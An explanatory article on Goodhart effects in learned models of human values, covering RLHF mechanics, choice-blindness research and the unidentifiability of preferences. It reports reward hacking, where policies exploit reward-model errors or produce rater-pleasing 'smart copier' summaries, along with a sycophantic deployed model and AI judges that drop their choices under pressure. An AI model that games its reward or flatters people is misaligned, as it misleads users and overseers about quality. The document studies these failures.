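# Goodhart Effects on Learned Models of Human Values: Limited Introspection and Distribution Shift

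## How an AI system comes to act on a model of human values

A value model is a learned function that scores options by how good people find them. AI developers fit such functions to human evidence, meaning the choices, ratings and statements that people provide, and then use the scores to train an AI system or to choose among its outputs. The function stands in for the target values: whatever it is that people actually care about in the matter at hand. (Researchers dispute whether people always have definite values for a model to capture.)

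A proxy can agree with its target in most cases and still be a bad thing to optimise. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy weakens or reverses its link to the target. This is a worry for models of human values because people cannot fully report what drives their judgements, which makes the evidence faulty from the start, and because AI systems later meet situations unlike those the evidence came from.

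### Why developers learn values instead of writing them down

The older way to give a machine a goal is to write a formula for it. This works for many games, where the rules define winning, but it works badly for household chores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. To train it by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward), somebody must express "clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how. A rough formula will often produce behaviour that earns the reward without satisfying the person who wrote it. Demonstrating the task helps only where a human can perform it, which rules out tasks such as steering a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman body.

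People can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither define nor demonstrate. But they cannot watch everything a system does in training, since reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach of collecting a small number of human judgements, fitting a function to them, and using that function to score the rest of the behaviour. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour they had no formula for scoring. Learning from people sometimes works better than a formula even where one exists. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting system outperformed one that learned from the game's own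 score.

### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the stages of what is now a fairly standard process for language models. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Next, they show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. They use these human comparisons to fit a reward model, which is a value model used to train or select a system's outputs. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, developers adjust the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its outputs, so that its answers score highly.

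Raters compare answers instead of scoring them because people find it hard to score consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked to give an absolute score, and Christiano and colleagues found the same problem with video clips of robots.

A formula called the Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the choices:

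P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Raters should therefore prefer A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. To fit the scoring function, the developer starts with the raters' choices and searches for the function that makes them most probable. Elo ratings in chess are based on the same idea.

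The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the choices equally well. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding any fixed amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A reward model fitted this way can rank five bad answers correctly and contain no information about whether even the top one is acceptable.

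The formula also treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale, and there is a lot of disagreement. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the labelers they had hired 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Mistakes also don't become as rare as the formula implies when the gap in scores grows. At a gap of 5, it predicts that raters will pick the worse option about once in 150 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which makes the error rate at least 5% however large the gap. Zhao regards the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process, useful because it yields a simple training rule.

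### From scores to behaviour

The simplest way to act on a reward model is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from the policy, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Both apply optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for a high score.

To compare the two, researchers measure how far each moves the policy from its starting point, usually with the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. They draw outputs from the new policy, divide each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. If the new policy draws only from what used to be the top 1% of outputs and keeps their relative odds, every output it produces is 100 times as likely as before,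 and the divergence is log(100), or about 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

For best-of-n, many papers give the divergence as log(n) - (n-1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this is only an upper limit. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With n = 10, the worse one is selected only if all ten draws produce it, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The formula gives 1.4 nats, but the true divergence stays below log(2), about 0.69, because an output that started with a probability of one half cannot become more than twice as likely. The formula is close to right for long texts, where the same output rarely appears twice. It grows slowly with n. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats requires an n of around 60,000, whereas reinforcement learning could typically reach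 10 nats in tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall.

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty with the language model GPT-2. They wanted it to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, and to keep the text coherent, since their raters judged only style on some tasks.

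The penalised problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the old probability of each output by exp(r/β), where r is the score and β the weight of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.5, if one output scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. The factor is the same when the extra point is an error by the reward model.

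Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Liu and colleagues derive it from the same penalised objective and the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the policy's probabilities still contain an implicit value model. According to Zhao, such methods only change where the proxy appears and can still over-optimise.

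### An assistant that arranges visits

For example, an AI assistant might arrange daily visits for a woman who lives alone. Her daughter, two neighbours and a volunteer from a local charity have told it when they are free. Each evening it offers her two plans for the next day, which differ in who comes, when, for how long, and whether they stay in or go out. She picks one, and sometimes remarks afterwards that the afternoon went quickly, or that people needn't trouble themselves on her account.

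The assistant fits a value model to the human evidence, which consists of her picks and remarks. It counts a warm remark as another vote for that day's plan over the one she turned down. All the evidence comes from a single spring, when she is in good health and her four visitors all live nearby. The developer leaves 30 of her choices out of the fitting to test the model, which predicts 27 of them correctly. The assistant then stops asking her. For each day, it generates 300 possible plans and books the highest-scoring one (best-of-n selection with n = 300).

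### The argument

The case for expecting trouble from such systems has five premises.

1. The system acts on a value model learned from human evidence.
2. The evidence is systematically flawed, because people have limited introspective access: a limited ability to know, by looking inward, what they value and what causes their judgements.
3. The system uses the model where the evidence does not reach.
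4. Optimisation favours options that the model overrates.
5. Better modelling cannot remove all such errors.

Conclusion: outcomes can be poor even when the model does well in tests.

Premise 1 describes current practice. Premise 2 depends on the word "systematically". Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but a bias that raters share does not. A model that treats their choices as accurate is then misspecified, meaning that it contains a false assumption that more data of the same kind will not correct. Ziegler and colleagues may have seen this happen. They trained models to summarise using 60,000 human comparisons and got what they called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred the results even to reference summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm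 accuracy. If so, further comparisons would only have reinforced the copying. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Even if raters did use a shortcut, that is not evidence of failed introspection, so the claim about introspection needs support from psychology.

Premise 3 concerns distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was learned from and those it is used in. Optimisation itself causes part of the shift, because as a policy changes, it starts to produce kinds of output that no rater has seen. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to comparisons from the start of training on the game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. They addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changed.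 Ziegler and colleagues tried the same approach. On one summarisation task, raters preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time, though on simpler style tasks fresh comparisons made no real difference. Fresh comparisons deal with shift that training causes while raters are still available, but not with changes in the world after the raters stop.

As for premise 4, *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the forum LessWrong, puts the point generally: a powerful agent that optimises a proxy will implicitly seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the true value. No ill will or cunning is necessary. If the scores of the 300 visit plans contain errors in both directions, the plan at the top is likelier than most to owe its place to an error in its favour. (This is the simplest of four mechanisms that produce Goodhart effects.)

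Premise 5 is the most open to challenge. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that fully translating a developer's intent into a formal objective is impossible in practice, so misspecification is inevitable. If so, some error will always remain, but it may be small, or it may lie where an optimiser will not find it. Premise 5 leaves these possibilities open, so the conclusion is only that outcomes "can" be poor.

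Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons they held back from the fitting. These tests can miss the model's errors because the comparisons come from the same raters, with the same blind spots, and concern ordinary outputs rather than the extreme ones that optimisation selects. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to judge a trained model with the same people whose ratings trained it. *Lecture 9*, which accompanies the textbook *RLHF Book*, describes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy". Its example is a 2025 OpenAI model that turned out to be sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). Expert testers had said that the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

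### Two neighbouring problems

An AI system can also go wrong when its value model is right. Suppose the visits model captured exactly what the woman cares about, and the developer used its scores to train the assistant's policy. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. If full calendars happened to score well all spring, the assistant may have learned to aim for full calendars. The fault would then lie in how training turned the scores into a policy, and improving the value model would not help. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls the belief that trained systems satisfy their objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation make it false however well the developer specified the objective. The five-premise argument does not depend on this kind of failure, and applies most strongly to a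 system that pursues its score faithfully.

The other related problem is a hand-written score that leaves something out. A programmer might have told the assistant to maximise minutes of company and forgotten that the woman likes some visitors better than others. Anyone who reads that formula can spot the omission and add a term. Errors in a learned value model are harder to find because they are spread across its parameters, and the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used had 774 million of them. Learning repairs many omissions, because raters respond to things that no programmer thought to list, but it also introduces new ones. For example, the hand-written rewards for the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used included a penalty on large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The researchers removed it because a person watching a video clip cannot see torque and so cannot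 express a preference about it.

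## What people can and cannot report about their own values

Limited introspective access (premise 2) covers three limits. People may not know why they judged as they did, may not notice when someone replaces their judgement with a different one, and may have no settled judgement on some questions until someone asks.

All three limits could affect the woman who receives visits. She might credit an enjoyable visit to her neighbour's conversation when she actually enjoyed it because he came before she was tired. If the assistant showed her the plan she turned down and thanked her for choosing it, she might explain what she liked about it. If it asked whether she would rather have one long visit or two short ones, which she has never considered, her answer might depend on how it phrased the question. These limits damage human evidence in different ways, and some are better supported than others.

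### Not knowing why

The best-known evidence that people misjudge the causes of their own choices comes from a survey. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

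Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own responses using general theories about what tends to cause what, rather than by looking inward. In the study that best supports this, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. The researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and readers who saw it only afterwards predicted much the same, so having read the description in context gave people no advantage over guessing its effect.

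Subjects could also reverse cause and effect. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked him, and most of them found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that these features had made them dislike him. This matters more for value learning than the stocking experiment does, because a system that relied on these students' explanations would conclude that they object to a foreign accent.

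Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. An influence that makes a response two or four times as common may not be its main cause, so subjects who named a different cause may sometimes have been right. The researchers also did not test whether coaching could improve people's reports.

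The stocking experiment is also an odd test of whether people know what they value, because no pair was better than the others and position may only have broken a tie. A shopper who said she chose a pair for its knit could be right that she cares about the knit and wrong only about what tipped this choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the case, argues that sceptical readings of it misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. The experiments show that people can be badly wrong about the causes of a judgement, but they are much weaker evidence that people don't know what they like.

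Unreliable explanations are less of a problem for a value model fitted to comparisons, because the developer collects raters' choices and can ignore their explanations. But raters cannot warn the developer about influences they are unaware of. A developer who knows that an option's position affects choices can show the options in random order, so that the effect averages out. Nobody can do this for an influence that neither the raters nor the developer has thought of.

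### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people even know which option they have just chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it.

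Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they identified later. The researchers called this failure choice blindness. Participants noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces looked less alike.

Participants' explanations after a swap were as confident, detailed and emotional as their ordinary ones. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had, which is clearly confabulation, the sincere invention of reasons. Others fitted the original face. One participant, for example, praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. When the researchers described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted the swaps.

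In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the comparison task that produces training data for reward models. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training. For four of the 20 pairs, the page that asked for a justification showed the answer the worker had rejected and said they had chosen it. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 workers missed all four. One of them had preferred an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

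The 91% figure shows how poorly people retain a choice, and their reasons for it, about a second after making it. It does not directly measure how many labels are wrong. Wu recorded each choice before making the swap, so a developer would fit a reward model to the labels the workers had actually given. The conditions also made forgetting more likely, since the texts were short and unfamiliar, nothing in the workers' lives depended on them, and the justification page displayed only one answer, leaving nothing to compare it with.

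Clear confabulation, where workers justified the swapped-in answer, was much rarer than failure to object. It occurred in 42 of the 200 trials. In another 69, workers raised no objection but wrote a justification that fitted their original answer, and in 71 the justification was too vague to match to either answer. Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks. The 69 trials are hard to interpret because these workers may have remembered their reasons without noticing the conflict, noticed it and kept quiet, or barely looked at the page.

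Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice swaps without reporting them. In two computer experiments with 64 participants in total, they measured pupil size, because pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported anything, and the researchers conclude that people detect the swaps but hesitate to say so. They call the evidence "conclusive", which seems too strong because some comparisons used data from few people. In the first experiment, only 11 participants had usable data for swaps they had not reported. A wider pupil might also reflect surprise that the person is not aware of.

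Participants probably leave some mismatches unreported because they trust the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. But politeness and trust are unlikely to be the only causes. Vogel, in the Lund University thesis *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports that choice blindness persists even when people are told to look for manipulation. Johansson and colleagues, by contrast, had "no doubt" that most people would spot the swaps at once if that were their task.

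Wu thinks covert noticing makes no difference to a developer, because a rater who notices an error and says nothing leaves the same corrupted label as one who misses it. This would apply to a system that asks people to confirm what it has recorded, though not to Wu's own experiment, where the label was already safe. For example, suppose the visits assistant told the woman each month what it had learned about her and treated silence as agreement. If it had got something wrong, her silence would be equally misleading whether she had missed the mistake or was too polite to mention it.

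The best evidence that people can do better comes from Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*. They repeated the face experiment with one change. On one of each participant's three swapped pairs, the experimenter handed the picture back face down and interviewed the participant before they looked at it. The interviewer steered the participant away from justifications and back to what they had seen, heard and felt while choosing. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews, but without an interview they did about as badly as the people in the original experiment.

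This partly tests the coached introspection that Nisbett and Wilson left untested. It shows that people can remember what they chose if somebody helps them go back over the choice while the memory is fresh. It is weaker evidence that they discover the true causes of the choice. To notice a swap, a person only has to remember which face they chose, and a long interview about the choice also helps them remember it. A shopper could remember exactly which stockings she picked and still not know that their position had influenced her. The method would also be hard to use on datasets as large as the one Wu drew on, which has 160,800 comparisons for training alone.

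### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much it would matter if some labels did not reflect what raters think. Wu randomly reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of Anthropic's training comparisons and fitted reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. On held-out pairs, accuracy measured how often a model gave the higher score to the answer that the original raters had chosen. In the smaller model, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points at 30%. The margin, or how much higher the chosen answer scored on average, fell by half with about 16% of the labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check can miss serious damage.

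The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of the difference. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share s of the labels is reversed at random, then A wins in the data with probability

p' = (1 - s)p + s(1 - p)

If p is 0.9, the fitted scores should differ by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 19% of the labels are wrong, A wins about 75% of the time and the difference shrinks by half, to about 1.1. With enough data, A still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

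Wrong labels do harm mainly by changing the order of the scores, which happens because the data are limited. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller model ranked the answers differently from its clean counterpart in 11% of test pairs, and with 30% wrong, in 20%. Smaller margins do little harm in themselves. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, and in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty's weight β, which the developer has to tune anyway.

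Errors do more damage when they are concentrated on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal was nearly destroyed, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu also says that choice blindness is most common on close calls, but the evidence for this comes from language models, not from the 50 workers. The evidence from people is mixed. Johansson and colleagues found that the similarity of the faces made no difference, while Grassi and colleagues found that choice blindness depended strongly on how easy the options were to tell apart.

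Wu used a best-of-n test to measure what happens when a system acts on the damaged scores. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest from n of them, with n up to 64. A gold evaluator, a trusted scorer that stands in for the target values, graded the selected answers. With clean labels, selection raised the gold score by 0.335. With half of the labels reversed, selection did no better than choosing at random, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising as n increased.

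This result is less dramatic than it sounds. Reversing half of the labels at random makes them uninformative, so selection could hardly have helped. The best of 64 scores will also be higher on average than the best of eight, even if the scores are meaningless. The benefit also shrank progressively at lower error rates, which is more informative. The models trained on random labels still tended to prefer longer answers. Meaningless labels can therefore leave a reward model with a consistent bias, and an optimiser will select for it.

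Wu's gold evaluator was a reward model trained on the unreversed labels. The test therefore measures how far selection departs from this clean model, and the evaluator contains any flaws in the original human judgements. The experiment also does not show how many real labels are wrong. Wu's workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, but two people can disagree even if each has a stable opinion. Measuring the rate of unstable labels would require asking the same people the same questions again, which Wu leaves to future work.

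One response to unreliable raters is to use AI judges instead. Wu tested fifteen language models, most of them older or smaller ones, by telling each that it had preferred the answer it had actually rejected. Nine almost never accepted the false claim. Some relied on rereading their earlier reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Pressure was far more effective than misinformation, and the typical model switched in 91% of cases when Wu correctly stated its choice but said that the other answer was much better. AI judges may track their choices better than people do, but that is of little use if they abandon those choices when someone disagrees.

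### Showing instead of telling

Since people explain their preferences badly, a developer might do better to rely on what they choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches. First, 267 subjects chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and could consult their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they chose between the lotteries in 13 new pairs. The agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so subjects had good reason to write useful instructions.

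An agent given a subject's 13 past choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and an agent given the written instructions predicted 71%. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An agent with no information about the subject predicted 65%, so the choices added nine points and the instructions added six. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they did not come from the easy questions.

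Ellis and Huang attribute most of the difference to trouble putting preferences into words. To check this, they had Claude write instructions based on each subject's 13 choices. An agent using these instructions predicted 73% of the new choices, nearly closing the gap. That would be hard to explain if the subjects had no preferences to describe. Effort may have played a part, since the subjects wrote 239 characters on average and Claude wrote 1,546. The quality of the writing also mattered. When the researchers repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the subjects' own, but it predicted 74% of choices using Claude's.

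Claude inferred the better description from the subjects' behaviour, which does not show that they could have found it by introspection. The subjects had access to the same evidence, so a person who wants to instruct an AI system might do well to let it draft a description from their past choices and then correct the draft. The choice-blindness experiments are a reason not to trust those corrections too much.

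The results varied widely between people. Past choices predicted better for 46% of subjects and written instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Ellis and Huang also asked the subjects which of the two agents should decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not reliably different from guessing. Like the people who were sure they would notice a swapped photograph, these subjects misjudged how well they knew themselves, so a developer cannot rely on asking people which kind of evidence about them to trust.

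The advantage of choices may also be specific to this setting. Most of the new lotteries were slight variations on the old ones, so the experiment did not test distribution shift. A written rule, such as never risking a total loss, might carry over to unfamiliar problems better or worse than 13 examples do. A prediction also counted as correct if it matched the subject's later choice, even when that choice was a mistake by the subject's own standards.

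### Having no settled preference until asked

Psychologists, including Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, have argued that people often construct their preferences. In Wu's summary of this work, people form a preference while answering a question instead of recalling a stable one. If so, the wording of the question helps form the answer rather than distorting one that already existed. Wu cites research in which simple changes to wording or display shifted the preferences of people who label data for reward models.

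Choice-blindness experiments provide some of the more striking support. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cite earlier studies in which people came to like a rejected option better after an experimenter presented it as their choice. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found the reverse effect when participants reached an outcome they wanted through an incorrect action. The participants rejected the outcome with great confidence and later showed changed preferences. If a false belief about a past choice can alter the next one, the original preference cannot have been very firm. The visits assistant might therefore make the woman prefer mornings by telling her that she does.

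People may not notice when their own opinions change. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970) recorded subjects' opinions and, a week later, had them write essays against those opinions. Subjects who believed they had freely chosen to write the essays moved towards the position they had argued for. They then reported that they had held their new opinion all along.

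It is often hard to tell whether a person has no preference or just a complicated one. Some of the lotteries that Ellis and Huang used illustrate the problem. Suppose a person chooses $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, but then chooses a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, a person weights the value u of each outcome by its probability. Her first choice therefore implies that u(30) > 0.8 × u(40). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40), so she should have chosen the 25% chance of $30. Economists call such patterns Allais-type reversals. Ellis and Huang gave each subject four opportunities to make a reversal of this general kind, and three quarters of the subjects made at least one.

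A person who makes a reversal may still have a settled preference. She may always put a special value on certainty, in which case her preference is stable but the standard theory fails to describe it. Or she may decide afresh each time. Ellis and Huang lean towards the view that people who make more reversals have more complicated preferences. In their data, each additional reversal reduced the accuracy of predictions from written instructions by 4.1 points and that of predictions from past choices by only 2.6 points, which fits the idea that such preferences are hard to put into words.

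But these subjects' choices were harder to predict by either method, which would also be expected if some were close to arbitrary. Cumulative prospect theory can accommodate Allais-type reversals because it allows people to give probabilities more or less weight than their face value. Ellis and Huang used it to predict the new choices and got results similar to those from expected utility theory. This may be because many of the reversals were noise, or only because 13 choices are too few to fit the richer theory. The experiment never repeated a lottery pair exactly, so it cannot show how often people would contradict themselves.

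A developer can capture a complicated preference with more data and a more flexible model. But if people have no preference, more data will only show more precisely how they respond to questions asked in that particular form. If the woman has no view about whether one long visit is better than two short ones, a hundred more comparisons would still produce a score for each option, and the assistant would book her visits based on those scores.

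## Why human choices do not settle what people value

A developer who relies on people's choices instead of their explanations still has to infer the values behind those choices. Economists make a similar inference when they treat choices as "revealed preferences". In AI research the method is called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function (a function that scores actions) that would explain it.

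The search requires an assumption about how people get from values to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common ones. The simplest is that people always act optimally, which leaves no room for mistakes. Boltzmann rationality allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer. It assumes that a person takes each action with a probability proportional to

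exp(β × Q)

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action, if they act as well as possible from then on. The number β sets how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best action. (The third assumption, maximal causal entropy, is that people balance reward against a bonus for randomness.)

With two options and β = 1, Boltzmann rationality gives the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models. Fitting a reward model to comparisons is therefore a one-step case of inverse reinforcement learning, and it has the same weaknesses.

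### One acceptance rate, opposite values

Suppose the visits assistant asks the woman each morning whether she would like a visitor that afternoon, and she accepts 60% of the time. If an afternoon alone scores zero and β is 1, the inferred advantage of company is

ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

She seems to prefer company slightly. But this assumes that only the value of company and random noise affect her answers. She may be reluctant to ask for company because she doesn't want to be a burden, or she may accept out of politeness. Suppose that either motive shifts the score she acts on by 0.8:

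| Explanation | Effect on the score of company | True advantage of company | Acceptance rate without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Reluctance to ask | -0.8 | 1.21 | 77% |
| Politeness | +0.8 | -0.39 | 40% |

A reluctant woman would benefit from more visits and a polite one from fewer. Yet all three explanations predict exactly the same answers.

Asking her more often does not separate the true advantage of company, v, from the bias, b. Her answers depend only on v + b, so more of them only make the estimate of that sum more precise. After 100 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the inferred advantage, v + b, would run from about 0.02 to 0.83. After 10,000 it would run from 0.37 to 0.45. Any value of v would still fit as long as b made up the difference. This makes v unidentifiable, meaning that different values of v fit all possible data of this kind equally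 well.

Other evidence can separate v from b if it comes from a situation where the bias changes but the value doesn't. For example, the assistant could let her answer by pressing a button and promise that no visitor will learn her choice. If her acceptance rate rose to 77%, that would point to reluctance, and if it fell to 40%, that would point to politeness. The assistant could also check whether she ends visits early, or send visitors on randomly chosen days and compare her mood afterwards. But each test needs its own assumption. The button removes politeness only if she doesn't also care what the assistant thinks of her, and an early end to a visit may mean only that she was tired.

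### Why simplicity does not find the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases, false beliefs and mental limits. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. To give the learner every advantage, they assume that it already knows π, or what the person would do in every situation, so it cannot learn anything from further observation.

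Even then, every reward function R fits the human's policy π, because one possible planner ignores its input and always outputs π. This ambiguity matters for the AI system's regret, which is how much worse an outcome is than the best available one, judged by the target values. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, without some assumption about the planner, the system cannot rule out a regret of at least half the largest possible, whatever policy it follows.

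Scientists often face many explanations that fit the data, and they usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether simplicity would help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Some absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to the woman, they are:

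- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever action she takes and 0 to all others, and her planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates everything she does, and her planner always takes the worst action.

The proof relies on how little code it takes to get from one explanation to another. Given the simplest pair that explains her behaviour, one short instruction applies its planner to its reward function to produce π. A few more lines turn π into any of the absurd pairs. The absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, whatever that pair is.

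The sign of the reward function is also in doubt. Suppose the right explanation is that she wants company and pursues it fairly sensibly. We can reverse the sign of her reward function and add a step to the planner that reverses it back. This adds only a little code and predicts the same behaviour, but the explanation is now that she wants to be alone and consistently fails to arrange it.

These results assume a programming language in which the steps are short. In a contrived language, a single character could stand for the right explanation, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The results also hold only up to a constant, which may matter because each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability under the usual simplicity prior. An explanation 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely, so the proof does not show that the reversed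 explanation is as probable as the right one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the right explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would lead the learner away from it. The right explanation has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify which choices are mistakes. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) asked people about Allais-type reversals, respondents disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy π does not contain this information, so including it makes the program longer. If Armstrong and Mindermann's claim is false, the right explanation is among the simplest ones, along with the absurd ones.

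Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still does not rule out the explanation that she wants nothing. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but not a mixture that uses one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest.

People do infer one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Since their result applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. They hope that a learner given a few of these assumptions could infer the rest from data. Even a weak assumption would rule out a lot. For example, if people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, the woman does not hate everything she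 does.

This works better against the absurd explanations than against the 60% example. Nobody who knows the woman would think she wants nothing, but two sensible neighbours could easily disagree about whether she is reluctant or polite. People may also share fewer assumptions than they seem to. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

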